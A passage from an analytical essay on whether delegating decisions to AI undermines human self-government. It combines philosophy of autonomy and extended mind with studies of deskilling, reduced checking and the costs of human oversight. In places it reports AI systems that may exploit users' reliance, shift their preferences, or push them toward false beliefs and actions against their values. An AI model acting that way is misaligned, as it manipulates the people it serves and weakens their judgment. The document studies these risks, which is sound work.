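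An AI assistant could take the husband's place. Suppose a woman moves to Leeds on her assistant's recommendation, and her sister asks why. She passes Westlund's test if she can say what she hoped to find there and takes her sister's doubts seriously, even though the assistant suggested the move. She fails if she can only repeat the recommendation. But the test may be too easy. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who have absorbed an oppressive set of ideas can often defend it confidently. Someone who had absorbed her assistant's standards over ten years could probably do the same.

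Laitinen and Sahlgren count other people's respect as part of autonomy, yet they list willing deference among the threats to it. They also held in 2021 that machines could not literally respect anyone. On their view, a chatbot could help the student prepare for the seminar, but only the people in it could recognize her as someone worth hearing.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers doubt that the mind stops at the skull. They use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. A 90-degree turn takes about 300 milliseconds this way, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 in the head. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also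 count when part of it happens on a screen.

They then apply the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that because Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga, he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as she believed it before she remembered.

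If an AI adviser could play that part, the saver who defers to it would be drawing the conclusion herself, with a mind that included the adviser. It would then be wrong to say that the machine draws it. The table checks her case for the four features that Clark and Chalmers find in Otto's.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The saver's AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Yes, if she asks it about every decision on her savings |
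| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Usually, while the service is running |
| The person automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | Only if she defers |
| The information is there because the person consciously accepted it earlier | Yes | Yes for the preferences she gave it, no for a new recommendation |

The third feature, accepting an entry without weighing it, is awkward for defenders of sovereignty. It helps make the notebook resemble memory, but critics of delegation object to the same habit. Otto escapes their criticism because of the fourth feature, which means that when he trusts the notebook, he is trusting his own earlier judgment. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is essential, but without it a person's extended mind could contain beliefs she had never knowingly accepted.

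They thought in 1998 that the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. That exception covers far more people today. Unlike a notebook, generative AI also produces conclusions that nobody has written down. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for thinking that falls between what a person directs from within and what she extends into outside resources. A writer who types half a sentence and accepts the system's ending might be an example, since she neither composed the ending nor looked it up. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes a more active partnership, in which the student is still reasoning but an AI response prompts her to reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption.

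### Knowing things at second hand

Even people with excellent memories depend on others for most of what they know. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes in relativity, although he lacks the mathematics to read the papers that support it. He considers these beliefs rational because he has good reasons to believe that others have good reasons for them.

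Hardwig therefore rejects Kant's maxim of thinking for oneself as a general rule. Anyone who always followed it would have crude and untested beliefs, so thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. Checking up on the experts doesn't make a person independent of experts, since a patient who wants to know which cardiologist is good has to ask other doctors.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data took about 50 person-years, and analysing roughly a third of it took about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

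Other philosophers find this dependence easier to reconcile with self-government. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts rely on each other but denies that a layperson who trusts them has no evidence. Zagzebski argues that conscientious self-governance requires believing on authority. If that is right, the saver who trusts her adviser because of its ten-year record is governing herself when she defers to it.

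Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence. Claims about fund fees and life expectancy clearly qualify, but whether to profit from arms sales is mostly not a question of evidence. He also says he can choose where to be independent. Someone might rely on experts for nearly everything and still work out for herself how to vote.

### Environments and artificial persons

Daniele Cavalli, a doctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, dismisses absolute self-sovereignty as a fantasy in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He describes autonomy as a process that involves a person's brain, body and surroundings and expands or contracts with circumstances.

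Part of Cavalli's evidence comes from Lund University, where experimenters asked people to pick the face they found most attractive and then handed them one they had not picked. Most did not notice, and went on to explain the choice as if they had made it. Cavalli infers that people's authorship of their choices is weaker than they think. A choice between faces is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and someone who had spent six months deciding whether to leave her job would surely notice if the decision were switched. But the experiment is a problem for Westlund's test, because people who can explain a choice they never made could presumably also explain one that a machine made for them.

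Cavalli's version of the objection leads him to ask for stronger protection against AI. He still defends informed consent, criminal responsibility and freedom of conscience, but he wants to ground them in the conditions that make choice possible, and therefore to protect those conditions. He suggests automating tasks that take little thought while keeping people at work on the demanding ones, and he would put the burden of proof on whoever deploys an AI system. He considers algorithmic feeds different in kind from older propaganda, because a political speech has an author and a message that listeners can reject, whereas a feed keeps changing the surroundings in which people form their preferences.

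Treating autonomy as a matter of degree also carries a risk. Cavalli quotes the neuroethicist Eric Racine, who observes that the traditional ideal is so abstract that empirical findings do not threaten its value. If autonomy varies by degree, an official could cite a claimant's low autonomy as a reason to make decisions on her behalf. Cavalli rejects paternalism, but the idea of a spectrum does not rule it out, so he needs the older legal norms to do so.

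The political scientist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations are artificial agents, which people began building in the seventeenth century to overcome their own limits. Thomas Hobbes described the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as an "Artificiall Man", stronger than a natural man. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state had superhuman power to act but no superhuman intelligence, and it was supposed to work even with a fool in charge. Runciman gives the name "First Singularity" to the transformation that followed, in which life expectancy more than doubled. So people who fear that AI will take decisions away from humans may be overlooking how many decisions governments and companies took over long ago.

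Runciman doesn't find this history reassuring. The same artificial agents brought global wars and colonial exploitation, and he thinks people must now decide what kind of artificiality they can live with. He also notes that states and corporations have always depended to some extent on the people who make them up, and that AI may change this. A government that orders its army to fire on a crowd depends on soldiers who might refuse, but with autonomous weapons it would need far fewer of them.

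### When someone else owns the notebook

Otto's notebook has no aims and its maker gains nothing from where he walks, but the provider of an AI system may gain from what its users do. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) warns that AI companions may exploit people's reliance to keep them engaged. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises the possibility that the models behind AI assistants could alter users' preferences to meet an objective.

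Doctors and newspapers have interests too. Hardwig accepts bias and bad faith as grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, and they apply equally to a machine. How much they matter depends on who pays. A saver who pays a flat fee for her AI adviser has less to worry about than one whose adviser earns its owner a commission.

Defenders of sovereignty also reply that people can question experts and replace them. A patient can ask her doctor for reasons, get a second opinion and go elsewhere. Hardwig's argument implies that this has limits, because only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether the patient's objection is sound. She relies largely on other doctors to test their colleague's reasoning and expose bad faith. An AI adviser may be just as open to challenge if independent testers examine it and comparable rivals exist. But a saver who consults two apps that run on the same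 model does not get a second opinion. The reply therefore supports having several independent advisers more than it supports having human ones.

A provider can also change an AI system overnight. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar worry about Otto, whose notebook someone might steal or alter. They answered that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but that possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. They left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted. But providers routinely change many AI systems. If the printer revised some of Otto's addresses every month, he would be unwise to keep accepting them automatically. Once he started checking them, the notebook would no longer meet the third condition.

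The extended mind thesis may strengthen the case for sovereignty. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If the saver's adviser is part of her mind, a company that quietly alters it is doing something close to altering her memory, and she needs more protection than customers usually get. If the adviser is not part of her mind, a machine is drawing conclusions for her, and the original worry about deference still applies.

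### Questioning, revising and leaving

The objection holds if sovereignty means self-sufficiency, because nobody has ever been self-sufficient. People who tried to reason without help would also govern themselves worse, so the number of things a person does alone is a poor measure of her sovereignty.

She might instead be sovereign if she can question what she depends on, revise the terms and leave. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a study of socially assistive technology, supports this version. It defines dependence as lacking the power to set one's own terms, rather than, as is usual, as the opposite of independence. By this definition, a blind man who hires a guide and tells her where to go is less dependent than one who walks alone but can use only routes that a clinic has approved.

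The power to revise requires more than final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a user who decides whether to use an AI system's output does not necessarily control the action the system carries out, so the paper examines whether users can change a direction they gave earlier. A saver who told her AI adviser at thirty to take risks should be able to tell it at fifty-five that she has become cautious, and it should then stop buying volatile funds.

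Leaving is harder. Otto cannot do without a notebook, but he can copy his into a new one. The saver can leave her adviser if she can take her records and another adviser is available. Few people can leave their country so easily, and nobody can leave their upbringing. People have to question and revise dependencies like these instead, as citizens do when they vote out a government they cannot escape.

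A deeper difficulty is that people question one influence using standards they got from other influences. The saver can judge her adviser by what she learned from her parents, her colleagues and the newspaper. If her standards had drifted toward the adviser's, as McCord fears, and the adviser also summarised the newspaper for her, she would be checking the adviser against itself. Revisable dependence therefore requires several sources that do not all derive from one system. It also requires enough skill to compare them, and experiments are needed to show whether people who delegate to AI keep that skill.

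## Does delegation weaken judgment? The experiments

Researchers have tested whether people who delegate to AI keep their skills, but "weaker judgment" could mean several things. People may do worse at a task once the AI is gone, or check its output less while they still have it. They may also become less able to govern themselves by setting their own standards, questioning conclusions and acting on their doubts.

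Randomised trials have measured unaided performance, and the results range from clear losses to clear gains. The evidence that people check less is patchier, because much of it comes from logs, surveys and short sessions. Nobody appears to have measured people's capacity for self-government before and after a long period of delegation, although its loss is what Mill, Tocqueville and McCord worried about.

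### Students with an AI tutor

One of the larger trials took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of solutions. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

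Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and showed no statistically detectable deficit on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were helping. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted version as a "crutch".

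The students with GPT Base missed a chance to acquire a skill rather than losing one, and the exam covered only a small part of one school subject. The trial is good evidence that an AI that gives students solutions can make it harder for them to learn mathematics, but it cannot show whether those students also became worse at reasoning about anything else.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this trial alongside others with conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an AI assistant had raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. That would move an average student up to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. In trials with 1,222 people, however, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42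 standard deviations, which would move the same student down to about the 34th percentile. Barcaui (2025) gave a surprise test after 45 days, a longer delay than most researchers use, and people who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points below people who had studied in the traditional way.

An average of such results would not mean much. Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), whom Fan cites, estimate an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations in favour of AI in mathematics education, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.72, but warn of substantial publication bias. Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and found that only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power.

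Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with its own tests, making theirs one of the few studies with both a very large sample and a measure of what people can do alone. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They performed better when unsupervised but worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Other changes in those years may explain part of this, but the pattern is what one would expect if many students were having a chatbot do their exercises.

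### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of experience. All of them could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

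The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives 17%). The group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Every AI user finished both tasks, but four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. This matters for human oversight because anyone supervising AI-written code needs to be able to find its mistakes.

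Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
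| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with, and might have scored well with any tool or without one.

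The experiment also lasted about an hour, and nobody's job depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin did not include a group that got help from a human, so Hardwig might have objected that a programmer who asks a colleague to write her code may learn just as little.

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between versions of ChatGPT. This is some evidence that the experiments' findings apply to newer models, but not to agents that can finish a whole project without help. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to harm learning more, since they leave people with even less to do.

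### Doctors who already had the skill

Studying experienced doctors is a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. It turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

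In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An earlier meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI assistance raised detection by about eight points.

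The comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But the study had no comparison centre without AI, so a change in season or workload could have contributed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reasonably calls the result an early signal.

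A Norwegian trial published in June found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

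| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 1,000 or fewer earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

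Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the decline is temporary and fades once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up altogether. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the system, which did not help them find more polyps and had a sound signal that some found disturbing. If so, their results are weak evidence about what happens to people who depend on AI.

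The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. They might have been expected to improve over the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, so the lack of change could mean that the AI prevented some learning. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell. Some of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in the final phase.

Even if AI caused the entire Polish result, the result concerns the ability to spot growths on a screen. An endoscopist who misses more growths is not obviously worse at deciding how to treat her patients or whom to vote for.

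### Answers, hints and explanations

The trials' results differ less when grouped by what the AI did and what it left for the person to do. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the harm occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away.

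Fan summarises psychologists' explanation for this pattern. Retrieving something from memory, noticing an error and correcting it make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. An AI that supplies the answer does this work for the learner. If it gives an explanation instead, she still does some of the work, because she has to apply the explanation to her own problem and see whether it fits. Shen and Tamkin found that typing makes no difference by itself, as programmers who copied the AI's code out by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

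The best results may come from reversing the usual roles, so that the person does the work and the AI coaches. Kumar and colleagues (2026), also in Fan's review, had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students regulate their own learning when its design prevented it from giving answers.

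People do not necessarily learn most when an AI helps them least. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students who received direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts.

This evidence also has a gap. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI but not to different ways of thinking. One student can read a hint passively, while another can take a complete solution and test every line. Bastani and colleagues showed that a tutor's design affects learning, but the idea that it does so by changing who does the thinking is still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

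Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, draws a distinction that matters more for self-government, between who carries out a step and who decides what the step is for, how to judge the result and when to stop. A saver who has an AI system compare pension funds by her own criteria is in charge, even though the AI does most of the work. If she instead filled in a spreadsheet by hand, using criteria that the AI suggested and she never questioned, she would look more independent and get more practice at arithmetic, but the AI would have set the standard by which she chose.

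Ru offers a theory but no new data. If the distinction is right, though, hours of use and most of the tests described so far are poor measures of how much judgment people have handed over. A quiz about a Python library shows whether someone can do the work, but gives little evidence of whether she can decide what work is worth doing.

### Checking less

People can perform well alone and still stop checking when they have an AI. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025), as described in Aysa Fan's review, saw signs of this in an experiment with 117 people. ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Records of how they worked showed that those with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which Yizhou Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness".

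Doctors' visual search may change in a similar way. Troya and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that endoscopists' gaze travelled a shorter distance when a system was marking polyps for them. If they stopped searching parts of the screen because they expected the system to alert them, that habit might persist when the system was off, which would help explain the Polish result.

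Survey results are more mixed. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge workers who were more confident in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But the workers also said that some of their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it. Like other surveys, this one relies on self-reports and leaves cause and effect unclear.

Datasets from ordinary use are larger but show even less about what people were thinking. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Handa and colleagues (2025) classified about 47% as "Direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Some of these students may have checked the answer carefully after the conversation ended.

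Checking less is also sometimes sensible, as Lange's rule of deferring by default to a proven system implies. It is a problem when people don't check the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong. Researchers can measure this directly by mixing wrong answers in with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept.

Such an experiment would be more informative if it also paid some participants for accuracy and told some of them about their mistakes. If people caught far more errors when paid for accuracy, they would still have had the ability to judge and would have been saving effort. If payment made little difference, they might lack the skill, or the errors might be too hard for anyone to spot. The remedy depends on the cause, because an employer can change what it rewards in a week, while rebuilding a lost skill may take years. The Polish study cannot distinguish reduced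 effort from lost skill, since a doctor who looks less carefully and one who has become worse at recognising adenomas will both find fewer.

### What people hand over in private life

Researchers choose the tasks in an experiment, and they seldom choose personal decisions such as divorce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at what people ask for on their own initiative. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations. On a test set, its ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

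They looked for conversations in which the AI could give users false beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over actions that ought to express their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

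The individual patterns are closer to McCord's worry than anything in the trials. Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's message word for word and came back for the next one. Others asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted the verdict, or ended a relationship because the AI had called the other person toxic. Some who had sent AI-drafted messages regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and saying they should have trusted their intuition. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message do not tell the chatbot.

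In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average where they had adopted a false belief. This complicates Sunstein and Thaler's test, by which a nudge should leave people better off as they themselves judge. Someone who has come to believe falsely that her colleagues are spying on her may sincerely judge that the AI showed her the truth.

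Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

None of this shows that anyone's judgment got weaker. Sharma and colleagues say their measure "concerns outcomes, not capacities". For example, someone short of time might let an AI write her comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment might misstate her view even though she was able to write her own. Sharma and colleagues also don't count deference as harmful in itself. If McCord's car buyer asked an AI about every decision for ten years, they might classify her as at risk, but they would not count her as disempowered if the advice was accurate and suited her values. McCord would say she had still lost something.

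The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If one-in-1,300 events were spread evenly, a person who has 500 conversations a year would meet one about every two and a half years. If they are concentrated among a few people who consult the AI about everything, most users are unaffected and a small group is in serious trouble. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell which pattern holds, or follow anyone for long enough to see whether McCord's ratchet was operating.

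### A study that could settle the question

Fan proposes linking consenting people's records of AI use to their results on tests taken without AI. Researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. They would learn a good deal about skills such as mathematics and programming. To test the argument about self-government, they would also have to run the study for years and examine personal and civic judgment.

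Suppose researchers recruited several thousand adults for three years and randomly gave them different assistants for everyday questions about money, health and local politics. One assistant would recommend an option. Another would ask for the user's own view, then explain the considerations on each side. A third group would receive payment to decide such questions without AI. At the start, everyone would write down what they cared about and take a set of tests without AI. They would take similar tests every year, on questions they had not put to an assistant:

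- Read a proposal for a local tax with a mistake in its figures, and decide whether to support it.
- Choose between two pension plans, and explain the choice in terms of what matters to them.
- Respond to a confident recommendation that conflicts with the priorities they wrote down.
- State a view on a public dispute, and say what evidence would change it.

Examiners who did not know each participant's group would grade the reasons given, not the conclusions, because grading conclusions would mostly measure agreement with the examiners. They would also need to allow for people whose priorities had changed for good reasons, perhaps by asking what had changed and why. Paying a random half of the participants for careful answers would help separate lost skill from lost effort. A final test after six months without an assistant would show whether any decline was temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues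 suspect it may be among endoscopists.

The study would have to be large, because the effects might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each. It would also be hard to keep the unassisted group from using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite a warning. If a quarter of the unassisted group did the same here, the measured difference would shrink by a quarter and each group would need about 2,800 people. Comparing the two assistants would avoid much of this problem, but it would not show whether both were worse than no assistant.

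If people with the recommending assistant got worse even at questions they had never delegated, that would be the first experimental support for Tocqueville's claim that submission in small matters spreads to large ones. If they got worse only at the kinds of decision they had delegated, judgment would look more like a collection of separate skills, and a society could choose which ones to maintain. If they did not get worse at all, defenders of delegation would have a strong reply to the premise that it weakens judgment, at least for adults. But three years is short compared with McCord's ten, and people who learned to make decisions before they used AI might keep an ability that children growing up with it would never develop.

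## What human control costs in accuracy and speed

People who can still judge an AI system's answers must decide when to overrule it, even though it is usually right. Human control reduces accuracy whenever a reviewer replaces a good answer with a worse one, and it reduces speed whenever other people have to wait for her. Both losses lower static efficiency, the best result obtainable now. Sovereignty also conflicts with dynamic efficiency unless human control brings later benefits that make up for these losses.

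### When an override helps

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in a share a of cases, and a reviewer may override it. She corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers. Then:

accuracy with overrides = a + (1 − a)c − as

A reviewer's overrides raise accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the machine's accuracy, c is the chance that she overrides a wrong answer, and s is the chance that she overrides a right one. A machine that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

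The table applies the formula to 1,000 yes-or-no cases, of which the machine gets 950 right and 50 wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides one answer in ten at random | 5 | 95 | 860 |
| Is right 90% of the time, independently of the machine, and always imposes her own view | 45 | 95 | 900 |
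| Overrides 30 answers and is right about 20 of them | 20 | 10 | 960 |
| Overrides 50 answers and is right about 20 of them | 20 | 30 | 940 |

The reviewer who always imposes her own view catches nine in ten of the machine's errors but still makes the results worse, because she also changes right answers to wrong ones. If her employer recorded only the errors that people caught, she would look like the best reviewer in the table. The employer would also need to record the right answers she changed.

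As a machine becomes more accurate, it gets much harder for a human reviewer to improve its results. A machine that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones adds about ten errors, so she would have to correct practically all of the machine's errors to keep accuracy from falling.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the ratio a reviewer needs falls from 19 to 3.8, and even the reviewer in the last row does more good than harm. This is the case for giving the cleaner a hearing before an office stops her housing support, even if hearings slightly increase total errors. But the office could get some of the same benefit without a reviewer by setting the machine to refuse claims only when its confidence is very high.

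### Do people know when to override?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these results largely reflect how well people override the AI.

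One of the pooled experiments gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides made the AI's answers four points less accurate. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so their overrides made its answers 17 points more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people are worst at judging when to override an AI on the tasks where it outperforms them most.

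Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. An employer therefore can't learn from most of this research whether a human reviewer improves on the AI's work.

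Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this in future experiments, since other features of those studies could explain the result. It makes sense, though, because a person working on a separate part can't replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones.

Another approach is to use people only where they are likely to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. More than 420 online workers answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a rule chose between the human and AI answers based on how confident each side was. The AI alone got 68.9% right and the combination got 69.3%.

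The gain was limited for two reasons. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have added only about nine percentage points. The rule could also rarely identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on the hardest questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But people improved mainly by adopting correct answers the AI had suggested, and they did not improve significantly on questions where its suggestions were wrong.

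The participants were online workers, and some of the questions would defeat most scientists. A doctor who has examined the patient has information the machine lacks, and would probably be right more often than these workers were when the machine is wrong. However, GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models, which leave fewer errors for people to catch. All the questions also had right answers. The results are therefore of little use in judging whether a saver should own arms shares, because a machine's answer to that can't be right or wrong until she has said what she wants.

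### Waiting for the reviewer

Human review takes up a larger share of the total time as machines get faster, even if each review takes no longer than before. Suppose a programmer spends ten hours writing a software change and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from twelve hours to three, and review's share rises from a sixth to two-thirds. Even if the writing were instant, the change would still take two hours to review.

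*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents what one company did under this pressure. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). By April 2026, output per developer had doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

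The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read some of those carefully, but the pattern suggests that her attention was limited and she was already using all of it.

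The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or its benefits may take longer to appear. As He and colleagues point out, reversals miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among programmers, and the loss of that knowledge would go unnoticed until something broke. The company was keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so a more cautious firm might see smaller gains and less strain.

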